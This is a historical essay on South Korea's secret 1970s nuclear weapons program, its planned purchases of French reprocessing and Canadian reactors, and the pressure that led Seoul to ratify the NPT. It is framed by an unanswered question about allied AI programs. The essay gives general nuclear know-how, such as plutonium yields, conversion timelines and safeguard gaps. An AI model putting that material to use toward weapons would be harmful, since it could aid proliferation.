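# South Korea's 1970s nuclear weapons program, the American pressure that ended it, and what it suggests about allied AI programs

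## How a civil nuclear program can lead to a bomb, and what South Korea depended on

In the early 1970s President Park Chung-hee of South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons program, which most accounts call Project 890. Park, a general who had held power since a coup in 1961, doubted that the United States would keep protecting his country. American officials noticed signs of the program in 1974, and between 1975 and 1982 they pressed Seoul to give it up. South Korea never built a bomb. Much of the dispute was over a small plant for treating used reactor fuel, which South Korea had arranged to buy from France and which its officials described as a place for study and training.

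The United States was also South Korea's patron, meaning a strong state that protects a weaker ally and can therefore pressure it. It had promised to defend South Korea and kept troops and nuclear weapons there. South Korea was also counting on American reactors, loans and fuel for its first nuclear power stations.

### Two routes to bomb material

A nuclear bomb needs a material whose atoms split readily enough to sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice, that material is either plutonium or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235.

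Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not split easily. Enrichment raises the uranium-235 share, to about 3 percent for most power reactors of the 1970s and to about 90 percent for a bomb. The early stages take the most effort. To produce 30 kilograms of 90 percent uranium, enough for one or two bombs, a plant must perform about 6,900 units of separative work (the industry's measure of enrichment effort) starting from natural uranium, but only about 2,500 starting from 3 percent uranium. Enriching uranium for reactor fuel is therefore nearly two-thirds of the work of making bomb material. In the early 1970s, however, few countries could consider enrichment. The only full-scale plants pushed uranium gas through long chains of porous barriers, cost several billion dollars each and consumed enormous amounts of electricity. Gas centrifuges,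 which are smaller and far more economical, were still at the pilot stage.

Plutonium forms inside any reactor that burns uranium. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and then decays in steps into plutonium-239. A large power reactor makes about 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, but the plutonium stays in spent fuel that is too radioactive to handle without shielding. To extract it through reprocessing, operators working by remote control chop up the spent fuel, dissolve it in acid and use solvents to separate the plutonium and leftover uranium from the waste. The plutonium can then go into fresh reactor fuel or into a weapon.

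The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that inspects civil nuclear programs, has put numbers on the difference this makes. In its safeguards glossary the IAEA sets a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb after losses in manufacture, at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn various materials into finished metal parts for a bomb:

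| Starting material | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, already metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as a reprocessing plant produces | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These estimates assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested the processes, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. A country without a reprocessing plant would need much longer than the estimate for spent fuel, since it would first have to build the plant.

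This is why a small reprocessing plant can worry a foreign government more than a large power station. In October 1975 the American deputy secretary of state, Robert Ingersoll, discussed the French plant with South Korea's ambassador, who had argued that it was too small to matter. Ingersoll replied that it could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium if it ran without interruption for a year. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, equates that with about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. Twenty kilograms is two and a half significant quantities by the IAEA's measure.

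The reprocessing plant had little use for generating electricity. South Korea's first power reactor, Kori-1, did not enter commercial service until 1978, so in 1975 the country had no spent power-reactor fuel to recycle. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*, written that year for Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, the two National Security Council staff members judged that the power program would not need reprocessing for several years and perhaps not for the foreseeable future. In a paper that the National Security Archive has published, the State Department wrote that South Korea had "no economic need" for the plant. The plant could have been for training, as South Korean scientists insisted, but people trained in reprocessing also learn how to make bomb material.

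The type of reactor matters too, though less. The light-water reactors that American firms sold use ordinary water as coolant and need enriched fuel. To refuel one, the operators must shut it down, let it cool and take off its lid. This takes four to six weeks, and they replace a quarter or a third of the fuel each time. Inspectors can plan around the shutdown and count the fuel assemblies. The Canadian CANDU reactor uses heavy water, in which the hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium. Heavy water absorbs fewer neutrons than ordinary water, so the reactor can run on natural uranium. Its operators replace fuel bundles while it is running.

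Both features help a government that wants plutonium. It does not need a foreign supplier of enriched uranium, and it can remove fuel early without an obvious shutdown, while the plutonium is still mostly plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon designers prefer. The State Department told its embassy in Seoul in March 1975 that CANDUs presented "fewer obstacles" to diverting fuel rods than light-water reactors did. Park's planners had seen the same advantage. According to Han, in *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons*, the plan that Park approved in 1972 combined CANDU power reactors and a research reactor from Canada with reprocessing technology from France. Ferguson recounts that the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test came from a heavy-water research reactor, Cirus.

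The difference between the two types of reactor is easy to exaggerate. The operators of a light-water reactor can also shut it down early, and the IAEA applies its 8-kilogram threshold to almost all plutonium, regardless of which reactor produced it. Fuel from either type must be reprocessed before its plutonium can be used in a bomb.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. South Korea signed it early but ratified it only in 1975. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, or any other nuclear explosive, and they accept inspection of their civil nuclear work. The treaty does not forbid them to enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or keep separated plutonium for peaceful purposes. It also permits some military uses, such as fueling a submarine's reactor, for which a state may take nuclear material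 out of inspection under an arrangement with the IAEA. A member can leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

A government can therefore go a long way towards a bomb without breaking any promise. It can build the reprocessing plant, train the chemists, store the plutonium and put off the decision to make a weapon. Specialists now call this nuclear latency, which means having the materials and skills to build a bomb quickly without having built one. Burr notes that American officials used to call it "nuclear pregnancy". *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors* (Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard, 2004) reports that State Department planning staff privately warned their superiors in 1968, before the treaty took effect, that members could amass weapons-usable fuel in the name of peaceful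 use and come within weeks of an arsenal.

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Operators keep records of what they hold, and inspectors compare those records with their own counts, measurements, seals and cameras. In a state that has accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, the IAEA tries to detect the removal of declared material, the secret production or processing of material at declared sites, and any material or activity the state has not declared. The IAEA offers credible assurance but says it cannot offer certainty. Much of the value of safeguards is deterrence, since a government that expects inspectors to catch it early may not try.

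Inspections in the 1970s were weakest at detecting undeclared activity, because inspectors concentrated on the sites that governments had declared. The IAEA began to look harder at whole countries only in the 1990s, after hidden material and activities were discovered in states under full safeguards. In 1997 it adopted a model for an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Inspectors are now better able to detect undeclared activity, but they still cannot rule it out everywhere. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had both full safeguards and a protocol in force in 2024. The IAEA could conclude for 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, but for 61 it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

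At a declared reprocessing plant, the main problem is that inspections do not guarantee enough time to respond. If Seoul had expelled the inspectors and seized the plutonium, the table above suggests that it could have had bomb parts within weeks, assuming the rest of the weapon was ready. Measurement error was a smaller concern. Plutonium flows through a reprocessing plant as a liquid, so inspectors have to measure it instead of counting fuel assemblies, and in a big commercial plant small errors can add up to enough for a bomb. At a plant separating 20 kilograms a year, however, an error of 1 percent would come to only 200 grams. This lack of time explains the American position. When a South Korean official pointed out in 1975 that the French plant would be under IAEA safeguards and also open to American inspectors, Myron Kratzer of the State Department answered that the quality of the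 safeguards was not the main concern. Washington objected to having any plutonium facility on South Korean soil.

Washington had some reason to rely on the NPT. Burr thinks South Korea would have found it hard to produce plutonium without inspectors noticing, and that the last steps to a weapon would have meant renouncing the treaty and provoking a crisis with Washington and across the region. Lodal and Elliott presented relying on the treaty to Kissinger as a real option. They also told him that some in Congress regarded such commitments as "paper assurances", and that South Korea's neighbours would judge its intentions by the plant, whatever Seoul had signed.

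### South Korea's dependence around 1970

South Korea faced a hostile North Korea backed by the Soviet Union and China, and it relied on the security guarantee, the American promise to defend it. The promise rested on the mutual defense treaty of 1953, which commits each side to meet an armed attack on the other "in accordance with its constitutional processes". That wording lets Washington decide how to respond, so South Korean leaders judged the promise largely by the American forces stationed in their country.

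In early 1970, about 63,000 American troops were in South Korea, including two army divisions. President Richard Nixon decided that year to bring one division home, and 20,000 troops left in 1971. By 1973, 42,000 remained, according to *Limited Retrenchment in East Asia*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history. (The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Alliance* lists about 28,500 in February 2026.) An American general also held operational control of South Korea's own armed forces, about 600,000 men, through the United Nations Command left over from the Korean War.

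American nuclear weapons had been in South Korea since January 1958. Hans Kristensen's *A history of U.S. Nuclear Weapons in South Korea* (Federation of American Scientists, 2005) puts the stockpile at a peak of some 950 warheads in 1967 and about 540 in 1976. They included bombs, artillery shells, missile warheads and land mines. Seoul had no say over any of them, and Washington could withdraw them without asking. Han writes that Washington sent the first ones without notifying the South Korean president, and afterwards refused to tell his government how many there were or where they were kept. Not all of them were there to defend South Korea. In 1974 four American fighters at Kunsan air base were armed with nuclear bombs, and Kristensen thinks their targets were probably in China.

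South Korea also depended on American money. According to the Pentagon history, the United States spent nearly $1 billion on South Korea in fiscal year 1972, a figure that covers the cost of keeping American troops there as well as economic and military aid. To soften the troop withdrawal, Nixon's administration had also promised $1.5 billion in grants, sales and transfers of arms over five years to modernise the South Korean forces. Congress soon fell behind on the promise, cutting a request of $235 million for fiscal year 1973 to $150 million. Laird reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* that Park had called the country's stability and development direct results of American aid.

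South Korea did have some strengths of its own. The Interagency Korean Task Force, a group of American officials reviewing policy in 1969, found that its economy was growing by some 10 percent a year and that its army could probably take on more of the defence against North Korea. Washington was already phasing out economic aid. The task force described the relationship as moving from dependence towards partnership, but it expected South Korea to remain "heavily dependent" on the United States in the gravest emergencies, which are the situations in which a government might want its own bomb.

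The civil nuclear program also depended on the United States. South Korea had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in 1956 and obtained its first research reactor under it. American law requires such an agreement before American firms can export reactors or fuel. These are now usually called 123 agreements, after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Kori-1 was an American light-water reactor that needed enriched uranium, and in 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had still not licensed the export of its fuel. South Korea was also seeking $249 million in credits for a second American reactor, Kori-2, from the Export-Import Bank, the US government's lender to foreign buyers of American goods. Congress had a chance to object to the credits.

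American control over the spent fuel was less clear-cut. Washington claimed a veto over reprocessing any fuel from reactors it had supplied, and Seoul accepted the claim in 1975, but Lodal and Elliott privately called it a "tortured interpretation" of the agreement. CANDU reactors would reduce South Korea's dependence on the United States, because they needed no enriched uranium and their fuel would not be American, but Canada was also asking for a veto over reprocessing.

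The United States had many ways to hurt South Korea, but some, especially threatening the security guarantee, could have given Park more reason to want a bomb. How did the pressure work, and which parts of it influenced Seoul? Would Washington do the same again if an ally's state-backed program were building frontier AI?

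## The secret program, 1970 to 1974

Park set out to acquire nuclear weapons while the United States still kept hundreds of its own in South Korea. He was no longer sure that an American president would use them on his behalf, or even leave them in the country.

### Why Park wanted a nuclear option

His doubts went back to January 1968, when North Korean commandos raided the Blue House, the president's office and residence in Seoul. Days later, on 23 January, North Korea seized the USS *Pueblo*, an American spy ship, with its crew. American officials urged Seoul to show restraint over the raid and, according to Han, decided on their own to negotiate secretly with North Korea over the ship. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American EC-121 spy plane in international airspace. Nixon ordered preparations for retaliation, including a nuclear attack, but took no military action.

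In 1969 Nixon announced the Nixon Doctrine, which asked Asian allies to take the main responsibility for their own defence. In early 1970 he decided to bring 20,000 American troops home from South Korea. Park objected strongly, and he had some reason to feel cheated, since South Korean soldiers were fighting beside the Americans in Vietnam. Then in 1971, without consulting Seoul, Nixon made his opening to China, which had fought against South Korea in the Korean War. Hayes and Moon (2011), in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, write that Park wondered whether Washington would also start talking to North Korea without his knowledge. In February 1973 Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, told the South Korean foreign minister that his country basically needed to build up its own military and rely on itself.

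Historians disagree about which of these events counted most. Jang's *The Evolution of U.S. Extended Deterrence and South Korea’s Nuclear Ambitions* (2016) traces Park's decision to doubts about the American commitment that had been growing through the 1960s. Burr quotes Jang as calling the troop withdrawal "a major catalyst". In Jang's account, Park feared that Washington would abandon South Korea if broader American strategy required it. Some American officials did see the country in these terms. *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* (2011), the journal version of Hayes and Moon's article, quotes in its notes an interdepartmental group that reviewed Korea policy in April 1973. The group acknowledged a special relationship born of the Korean War but said that "our basic interests in the Korean peninsula are strategic". Its chairman, Richard Sneider, became ambassador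 to Seoul the following year.

*The first nuclear crisis in the Korean Peninsula, 1975–76* (Choi, 2013) puts more weight on Vietnam. It dates the first secret discussions in Park's government to 1972 and connects them with American difficulties in Vietnam. The fall of Saigon in April 1975 led Park to speed up the program. He wrote in his diary of people who had lost their country because they believed others would save them.

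Saigon fell more than two years after the date usually given for Park's approval of a weapons plan, so its fall cannot explain why he began, though it may well explain why he persisted with the program in 1975. Jang's account of the origins fits the order of events better, though Choi also starts the story in 1972 and both agree that Park saw the United States retreating from Asia. They differ more over the program's purpose. Choi describes it as a "trump card" in negotiations with Washington, which is hard to reconcile with the years before late 1974, when Park was hiding the program from the Americans and so could not bargain with it.

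Hayes and Moon argue that Park wanted the bomb mostly for political and symbolic reasons. They infer from his military career that he must have realised it would make South Korea more vulnerable to Soviet attack, but they cite nothing he wrote or said. Their main source, a CIA study of June 1978 called *South Korea: Nuclear Developments and Strategic Decisionmaking*, partly supports them. The CIA's analysts found that Seoul had not considered who would control the weapons, and that nobody had written a study of the case for and against them. But they also found an "obsessive" interest in missiles, which implied that Seoul wanted several warheads. South Korean engineers were choosing ranges that would reach Pyongyang and particular industrial cities in the North, which suggests that they had more than prestige in mind.

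Park's staff also concluded that Washington would oppose weapons work in the short term but would eventually tolerate a South Korean bomb. They based this on the example of Israel, which kept receiving American military aid despite suspicions that it was developing nuclear weapons.

### The plan and the people

The earliest plan that participants have described in any detail came from Oh Won-chol, a Blue House economic secretary who took charge of the defence industry. According to Han, the civilian-sounding Atomic Nuclear Fuel Development Plan covered the types of nuclear weapon, the number of each that South Korea would need, the process for producing weapon-grade plutonium, and ways of obtaining the material at high purity. Oh concluded that South Korea should develop plutonium bombs. Han dates Park's approval of the plan to 8 September 1972.

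Two institutes did most of the work. The Agency for Defense Development (ADD), part of the defence ministry, was responsible for weapons and missiles. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a civilian body founded in 1959, sought plants that could supply plutonium. In the CIA's 1978 study, "890" is the code name of the ADD's program, but many later writers use "Project 890" for the whole effort, including KAERI's purchases.

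By 1975 the ADD's executive vice president was running three isolated teams, working on missiles, nuclear warheads and chemical warheads. From 1972 the nuclear work had consisted of one physicist and an explosives technician who helped him. Park authorised a proper design effort only in December 1974, and the ADD then recruited South Korean scientists from abroad. By mid-1975 it had groups working on warheads, high explosives and computer codes, with about fifty scientists and technicians in warhead design. CIA analysts wrote that the warhead group "suffered from internal squabbling and technical incompetence" and had apparently made little progress. The missile team was much larger, with more than 250 people by mid-1976.

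KAERI was modest too. The CIA's *South Korean Capabilities for Nuclear Weapons Development* (1975), an interagency study released in October 2024, put KAERI's professional staff at 217 in March 1974. Forty-five had doctorates, but only eight of those were in physics and nuclear engineering. KAERI had spent about $21 million in its first fourteen years. Apart from two American research reactors, its laboratories were not very well equipped by American standards, and its research was not very advanced.

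Accounts differ on who coordinated the two institutes. The CIA's analysts concluded in 1978 that nobody really did. Park refused to delegate oversight within the Blue House, and the institutes behaved like "unguided rockets". The ADD exaggerated its abilities to get a larger budget. Sung Gul Hong, a political scientist whose research Hayes and Moon summarise, describes a much more orderly program. In his account, Oh and another Blue House secretary, Kim Kwang-mo, directed a special team at KAERI and the missile program at the ADD, and they divided the work this way to hide it from the United States.

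The CIA's analysts counted Oh among the officials who turned against the weapons program in late 1975, although by his own account he had written its founding plan. Hayes and Moon do not resolve this apparent inconsistency. Wikipedia's *South Korea and weapons of mass destruction* also describes the Weapons Exploitation Committee, a covert government body on acquiring arms. Hayes and Moon do not mention the committee in their account of the CIA study, and its relationship to Oh's office is unclear.

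### What South Korea tried to buy

To make a plutonium bomb, South Korea needed a suitable reactor, a reprocessing plant, and people who knew how to handle the plutonium afterwards. It tried to buy the equipment for all of this abroad and could give a civilian reason for each purchase.

South Korea looked to France for the reprocessing plant. Kim Jong-pil, then prime minister, later told journalists that he had asked the French president in 1973 to export reprocessing facilities to South Korea. Choi also dates the talks with France from that year. The supplier was Saint-Gobain, a French company with a nuclear business. It is uncertain how far the deal had got by the end of 1974. Burr writes that the two sides reached agreement before India's nuclear test in May 1974, but in the following autumn or winter a French foreign ministry official told the Americans that the talks with Seoul were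 still at an early stage. The two sides may have agreed in principle and left the terms open.

South Korea wanted to buy CANDU power reactors from Canada, along with an NRX-type research reactor similar to India's Cirus. The research reactor had a civilian purpose, because experience with it would help South Korea build and run heavy-water power reactors. But in the second half of 1974, the Canadian ambassador in Seoul told Sneider that the South Koreans were "anxious" to have the research reactor and that Canada was "reluctant" to sell it, since South Korea might divert the plutonium. Canada later suspended talks on the research reactor but continued with the sale of a 600-megawatt CANDU.

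The CANDU also interested people who wanted weapons. In January 1975 South Korea's ambassador to Canada reported to Park that the country could build three to six nuclear missiles a year with one of these reactors. He did not think it could do so secretly, because the United States might restrict the supply of uranium.

Belgium was to supply a small plant for making mixed-oxide fuel, a reactor fuel that combines plutonium with uranium, and KAERI was negotiating a Belgian loan for it in 1975. The CIA's analysts later called this plant "the last key of the back end of the nuclear fuel cycle", the back end being the stages after fuel leaves a reactor. The plant would have used plutonium already separated at a reprocessing plant, and it could have given South Korea's technicians practice in working with the material. Hayes and Moon write that it could have separated enough plutonium for one bomb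 a year, but fuel fabrication plants do not separate plutonium. They may have confused it with the pilot reprocessing plants that South Korea had also tried to buy from Belgium.

KAERI's scientists could give Americans these civilian explanations in good faith. In the early 1970s KAERI's planners hoped to have a research reprocessing facility by 1975 and a commercial plant between 1982 and 1985. They wanted to start using the plutonium in 1987 or 1988 in breeder reactors, which produce more fissile material than they consume. The CIA's analysts accepted that most of these planners were thinking about electricity. But Blue House planners saw the same plants as necessary for a covert weapons program.

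### How much plutonium the purchases could have supplied

The Canadian research reactor would have made roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, which is the output of one megawatt over a day. Releasing that much heat requires splitting about one gram of uranium. In a reactor that runs on natural uranium, nearly as many uranium-238 atoms turn into plutonium as uranium-235 atoms split.

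Cirus had a thermal power of about 40 megawatts. If South Korea had run a similar reactor at full power for 250 days a year, it would have made:

40 megawatts × 250 days × 1 gram per megawatt-day = 10,000 grams, or 10 kilograms

The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so this would have been enough for about one and a half such bombs a year. A 30-megawatt reactor would have made only 7.5 kilograms in the same time, and South Korea would also have lost some plutonium in processing, so a fair estimate is one bomb a year, and sometimes two.

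The French plant could have separated 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for three bombs. The research reactor would have supplied only half that amount, while a large power reactor would have supplied ten times as much as the plant could handle. The supply of spent fuel would therefore have limited production until South Korea had power reactors running, and the size of the reprocessing plant would have limited it after that.

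Hayes and Moon, drawing on the CIA's 1978 study, give a lower figure of about one weapon's worth of plutonium a year for the reprocessing that South Korea was exploring. The figure of 20 kilograms depends on the French plant running all year without interruption, which would have been unlikely for a new plant with inexperienced operators.

South Korea's existing reactors were almost useless for making plutonium for a bomb. The larger of KAERI's two research reactors produced 2 megawatts of heat. Even at a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, it would have made half a kilogram in 250 days, so a bomb would have taken twelve years. It would actually have taken longer, because the reactor's enriched fuel contained less uranium-238. The CIA judged in 1975 that neither reactor was suitable for making plutonium for explosives.

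### How close South Korea was by the end of 1974

According to a November 1974 report by Kissinger's staff, Park had told South Korean journalists that he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. That deadline was never realistic, because Kori-1 would not be in commercial service by then and the country had neither a reprocessing plant nor a research reactor that could make useful amounts of plutonium.

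Kissinger's staff thought that South Korea could have a weapon by 1980 if it violated international safeguards. Two months later the CIA and other agencies judged that it would need at least ten years. The estimates differ partly because the later one concerned a program that avoided safeguards altogether. In one scenario South Korea would start building the Canadian power reactor in 1975, begin its own copy in 1979 and have it ready in 1987. It would also have to find uranium and heavy water that came without inspections, and build a plant to separate the plutonium.

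The agencies considered technology the most serious constraint, ahead of money. The same study put the cost of a small program, producing one or two weapons a year, at about $200 million before the first test. Spread over a decade, that was a small sum for a government that expected to spend about $1 billion on defence in 1975 alone.

In a plutonium weapon, high explosives must squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides, a process called implosion. CIA analysts wrote in 1978 that this was the most difficult part of putting a nuclear weapon together. Refining the design takes many explosive tests at a special site with a firing pad, a bunker, ultra-high-speed cameras and flash X-ray machines. At the end of 1974, South Korea's design team was still little more than the physicist and his technician. By 1978 the country had acquired some of the test equipment, but the CIA did not know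 where it was installed.

South Korea was much better prepared to deliver a bomb. It had two squadrons of American F-4D fighter-bombers, which the 1975 study called adequate for delivering a nuclear weapon to any target in North Korea. Park also wanted missiles, and on 14 May 1974 he started Baekgom (White Bear), a program to turn the American Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missile into a longer-range weapon against ground targets. South Korea had 72 of these missiles, and each could already carry a 1,100-pound (500-kilogram) warhead about 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) against a ground target. That was enough to reach Pyongyang from just behind the border, but the ADD wanted about 350 kilometres. According to one South Korean press account, the ADD hid its missile researchers behind the name "Daejon Machinery Depot" from September 1974.

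Park reportedly expected to have a new missile in about five years. According to the 1975 study, eight years might be possible, but ten was more realistic. The warhead would have had to be small, though perhaps not impossibly small. In 1978 the CIA expected a simple South Korean design to need 300 to 350 kilograms for the plutonium and explosives and another 100 kilograms for fuzes, power supplies and casing. The total of 400 to 450 kilograms was just within the 500 kilograms that the unmodified missile could carry.

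At the end of 1974, South Korea had aircraft that could carry a bomb and enough money to develop one, but no separated plutonium, no means of making it in quantity and no tested design. The CIA's analysts later concluded that Park wanted the ability to build bombs, as a "precautionary measure carrying a tolerable level of risk", but had not decided at that point to build them. His reported remark about 1977 suggests a firmer intention, but it is known only secondhand, and he may have wanted to reassure or impress his listeners.

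### When the program began, and why the record is thin

Writers give different starting dates for the program, partly because they count different events as the start.

| Date | What happened | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Cabinet-level officials discuss a nuclear weapons program | CIA study of 1978, in Hayes and Moon |
| July 1970 | South Korea first takes an interest in the bomb | Wikipedia |
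| September 1972 | Park approves Oh's plan | Han, from a South Korean magazine |
| December 1974 | Park authorises warhead design | CIA study of 1978, in Hayes and Moon |

The best-supported date for the start of an organised effort is 1972, but much of the evidence comes from a small group. The Wilson Center's *Excavating South Korea’s Nuclear History* explains that Oh described the plan in media interviews and that Kim Kwang-mo, who drafted it for him, later confirmed his account. The two men worked in the same office, and both had an interest in how the project was remembered. There is also some independent evidence. CIA analysts found that the lone physicist had begun designing a weapon at the ADD in 1972, and the approach to France followed in 1973.

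The CIA's date of late 1974 is harder to accept as the start of the whole program, because South Korea had by then been seeking reprocessing technology for more than a year. It makes more sense as the date when warhead design became a funded program with a staff. The Americans first noticed the program in 1974, so they may also have known less about its earlier years. Park's government most likely discussed the idea around 1970, adopted a plan to obtain plutonium in 1972 and added a serious design effort at the end of 1974.

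South Korean documents could settle the matter, but the country's archives hold little that deals directly with Project 890, even though the government normally opens its records after 30 years. Park's government was secretive and careless about keeping records, and officials may have destroyed some. Oh said Park kept the project's confidential papers in his personal safe. After Park's assassination in 1979, they allegedly passed to the new military government of Chun Doo-hwan. Years later, Oh looked for them in the National Archives but could not find them. He suspected Chun had given them to the United States, but nobody has produced proof.

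Historians believe that KAERI and the ADD stored many of their 1970s documents badly and then lost them. The science ministry also took part in the project, but the National Archives offers no detailed guide to its papers. The best South Korean records come from the foreign ministry, which negotiated with France, Canada and the United States. They cover the purchases much better than the weapons work.

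American records fill some of the gaps but have their own problems. When Burr published his collection in 2017, the CIA was still withholding all of the January 1975 study. The version it released in 2024 omits some passages, including parts of the discussion of South Korea's technical weaknesses. The 1978 study is fuller, but it was written after Park had suspended the program, and it relies on intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

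## Discovery and the American decision to object, 1974 to 1975

American officials adopted a policy against a South Korean weapons program about eight months after they began to suspect one, and they took nine more months to decide how hard to press Seoul.

### The evidence reaches Washington

In July 1974 Philip Habib, the departing American ambassador in Seoul, cabled that his embassy had a "visceral feeling" that most senior South Korean defence planners wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons eventually. He admitted that this feeling rested only on Seoul's growing independence in defence matters and its doubts about American commitments. Burr notes that his sources included conversations with South Korean diplomats and a newspaper editorial. One foreign ministry official had disclosed that the defence ministry and the Korean CIA opposed ratifying the NPT. More concretely, the American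 mission to the IAEA reported that South Korean experts were looking into reprocessing technology in Western Europe and considering a plant at home.

On 20 November, *Second Alert Report* (Lord and Packman, 1974) warned Kissinger, by then secretary of state as well as national security adviser, about Park's reported order for atomic bombs by 1977 and about signs that Seoul was negotiating with a French firm for a reprocessing plant. Lord and Packman did not know the plant's size and conceded that it might fit a purely industrial program. They knew more about the missiles. In August Park had set a 1977 deadline for a missile with a range of 500 kilometres, and that month his government had asked the American company Lockheed to help it build a rocket propellant plant.

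On 2 December the embassy, now under Richard Sneider, reported in a cable that Seoul had probably decided to start the first stages of a weapons program. It called the program rudimentary, since South Korea had neither plutonium nor a way to separate it, and warned that it lacked the expertise for a definite judgement. Smyser and Elliott later passed the cable to Kissinger with their advice in *Development of US Policy toward South Korean Development of Nuclear Weapons* (1975).

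That winter a French diplomat, Xavier de Nazelle, confirmed to Fred Iklé, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to both Pakistan and South Korea. Until then the Americans had relied on indirect reports. Another French official said that France would require IAEA safeguards, but only on the reprocessing plant itself.

The intelligence agencies began a joint study in December and finished it on 24 January 1975. In February, Iklé used its findings in *Nuclear Proliferation* to urge President Gerald Ford to act. He named Taiwan, Argentina, Pakistan and several other countries that might follow, and called South Korea a "first test case". He argued that if Washington could not restrain a country over which it had so much influence, larger countries might reconsider their decisions to forgo nuclear weapons. He accepted that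 using that influence might have serious drawbacks. Schlesinger gave the Defense Department's basic agreement in *ACDA Proposal on Nuclear Proliferation*.

An instruction to the Seoul embassy then set out the policy. Davis returned it to the State Department on 3 March with the White House's clearance (*ROK Weapons Plans*, 1975). Washington's "basic objective" was to discourage the program and to hold back any South Korean nuclear explosive or delivery system as far as possible. American officials would deny Seoul sensitive technology, both directly and through other exporters, press it to ratify the NPT, and watch its nuclear sites more closely. They feared that the Soviet Union or China might promise North Korea nuclear support in a war. They recognised that the program was partly a response to Seoul's falling confidence in the United States, but none of the measures they listed dealt with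 that.

Sneider thought the plan too indirect. He advised Washington to avoid "pussy-footing" and take a "direct, early, and firm" line with Seoul. The State Department preferred to settle its legal rights over American fuel and speak to Canada and France before objecting to the plant.

### What the estimates assumed

These documents contain three different dates for a South Korean bomb. The first, 1977, was the deadline Park reportedly gave his scientists. No American agency predicted that date.

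Lord and Packman judged that South Korea could have a nuclear device around 1980, but only if it was willing to break the agreements covering its reactors and their fuel and obtained a separation plant in the meantime. Their date was for a device alone, while the ten-year estimate that the March instruction took from the January study covered a limited number of weapons and the missiles to deliver them.

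According to the instruction, South Korea could realistically reach that point within ten years. The embassy thought ten years was too long, given South Korea's technical skills. By November 1975, officials assumed that Park might have a weapon in the early 1980s if he got the French plant on schedule.

The policy did not depend much on the exact date, because the March instruction was based on the argument that South Korea's neighbours would learn of the effort and react to it well before any bomb existed.

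### Canada and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Canada got South Korea to ratify the NPT in response to India's nuclear test of 18 May 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Before the test, Canada had been keen to sell reactors to South Korea. In August 1973 its negotiators had offered a CANDU power reactor and an NRX research reactor as a package. When they asked about the NPT, South Korea's acting foreign minister told them there were no immediate plans to ratify, and the negotiators did not press the issue.

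*Bringing Seoul into the Nonproliferation Regime* (Jang 2017) uses South Korean and Canadian archives to trace what happened next. The two governments had almost finished a nuclear cooperation agreement when India tested a nuclear device. On 10 June Canada presented amendments that would extend its controls to plutonium later produced from its reactors' fuel. Its ambassador hinted that without them Seoul might lose a loan of about 570 million Canadian dollars. KAERI objected that the demand was unprecedented, but the foreign ministry persuaded it to accept, and the South Korean cabinet approved the agreement in July.

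By then Canadian newspapers were attacking the sale, and in November officials in Ottawa suggested the cabinet consider ending the negotiations. South Korea's foreign minister, Kim Dong-jo, who was visiting that week, said he "might" ask his government to ratify the NPT if Canada made this a precondition. The Canadian cabinet hesitated, partly because it feared losing the sale to the Americans, but adopted the condition on 19–20 December. On 20 January 1975 the Canadian ambassador told Kim that Canada would reconsider the sale if South Korea refused to ratify.

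Three days later, ministers and senior officials met and recommended ratification. Park approved it on 7 March, the National Assembly, which he controlled, voted for it on 19 March, and South Korea deposited its ratification in Washington on 23 April.

Jang shows that the timing does not support the many histories that credit American pressure instead. On 24 January the State Department told the Canadians that it had not made ratification a condition of any dealings with Seoul. It did not send instructions to press for ratification until early March, after the South Korean prime minister had agreed. Some historians also cite a resolution in Congress to delay credits for the Kori-2 reactor, but a senator introduced it only on 7 March, and South Korean officials told Sneider of Park's decision the next morning, Korean time.

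The Americans had made clear that they wanted South Korea to join the treaty, and both governments knew that joining would help with Congress. But Canada set the deadline and had something to withhold if Seoul missed it.

After ratification, building a bomb would breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty unless South Korea first withdrew. Ratification also committed the country to IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, including any plutonium from the French plant. It did not end the weapons program. The officials who recommended ratification hoped to get both Canadian reactors in return, though Canada had promised only to discuss the research reactor, which was better suited to making plutonium.

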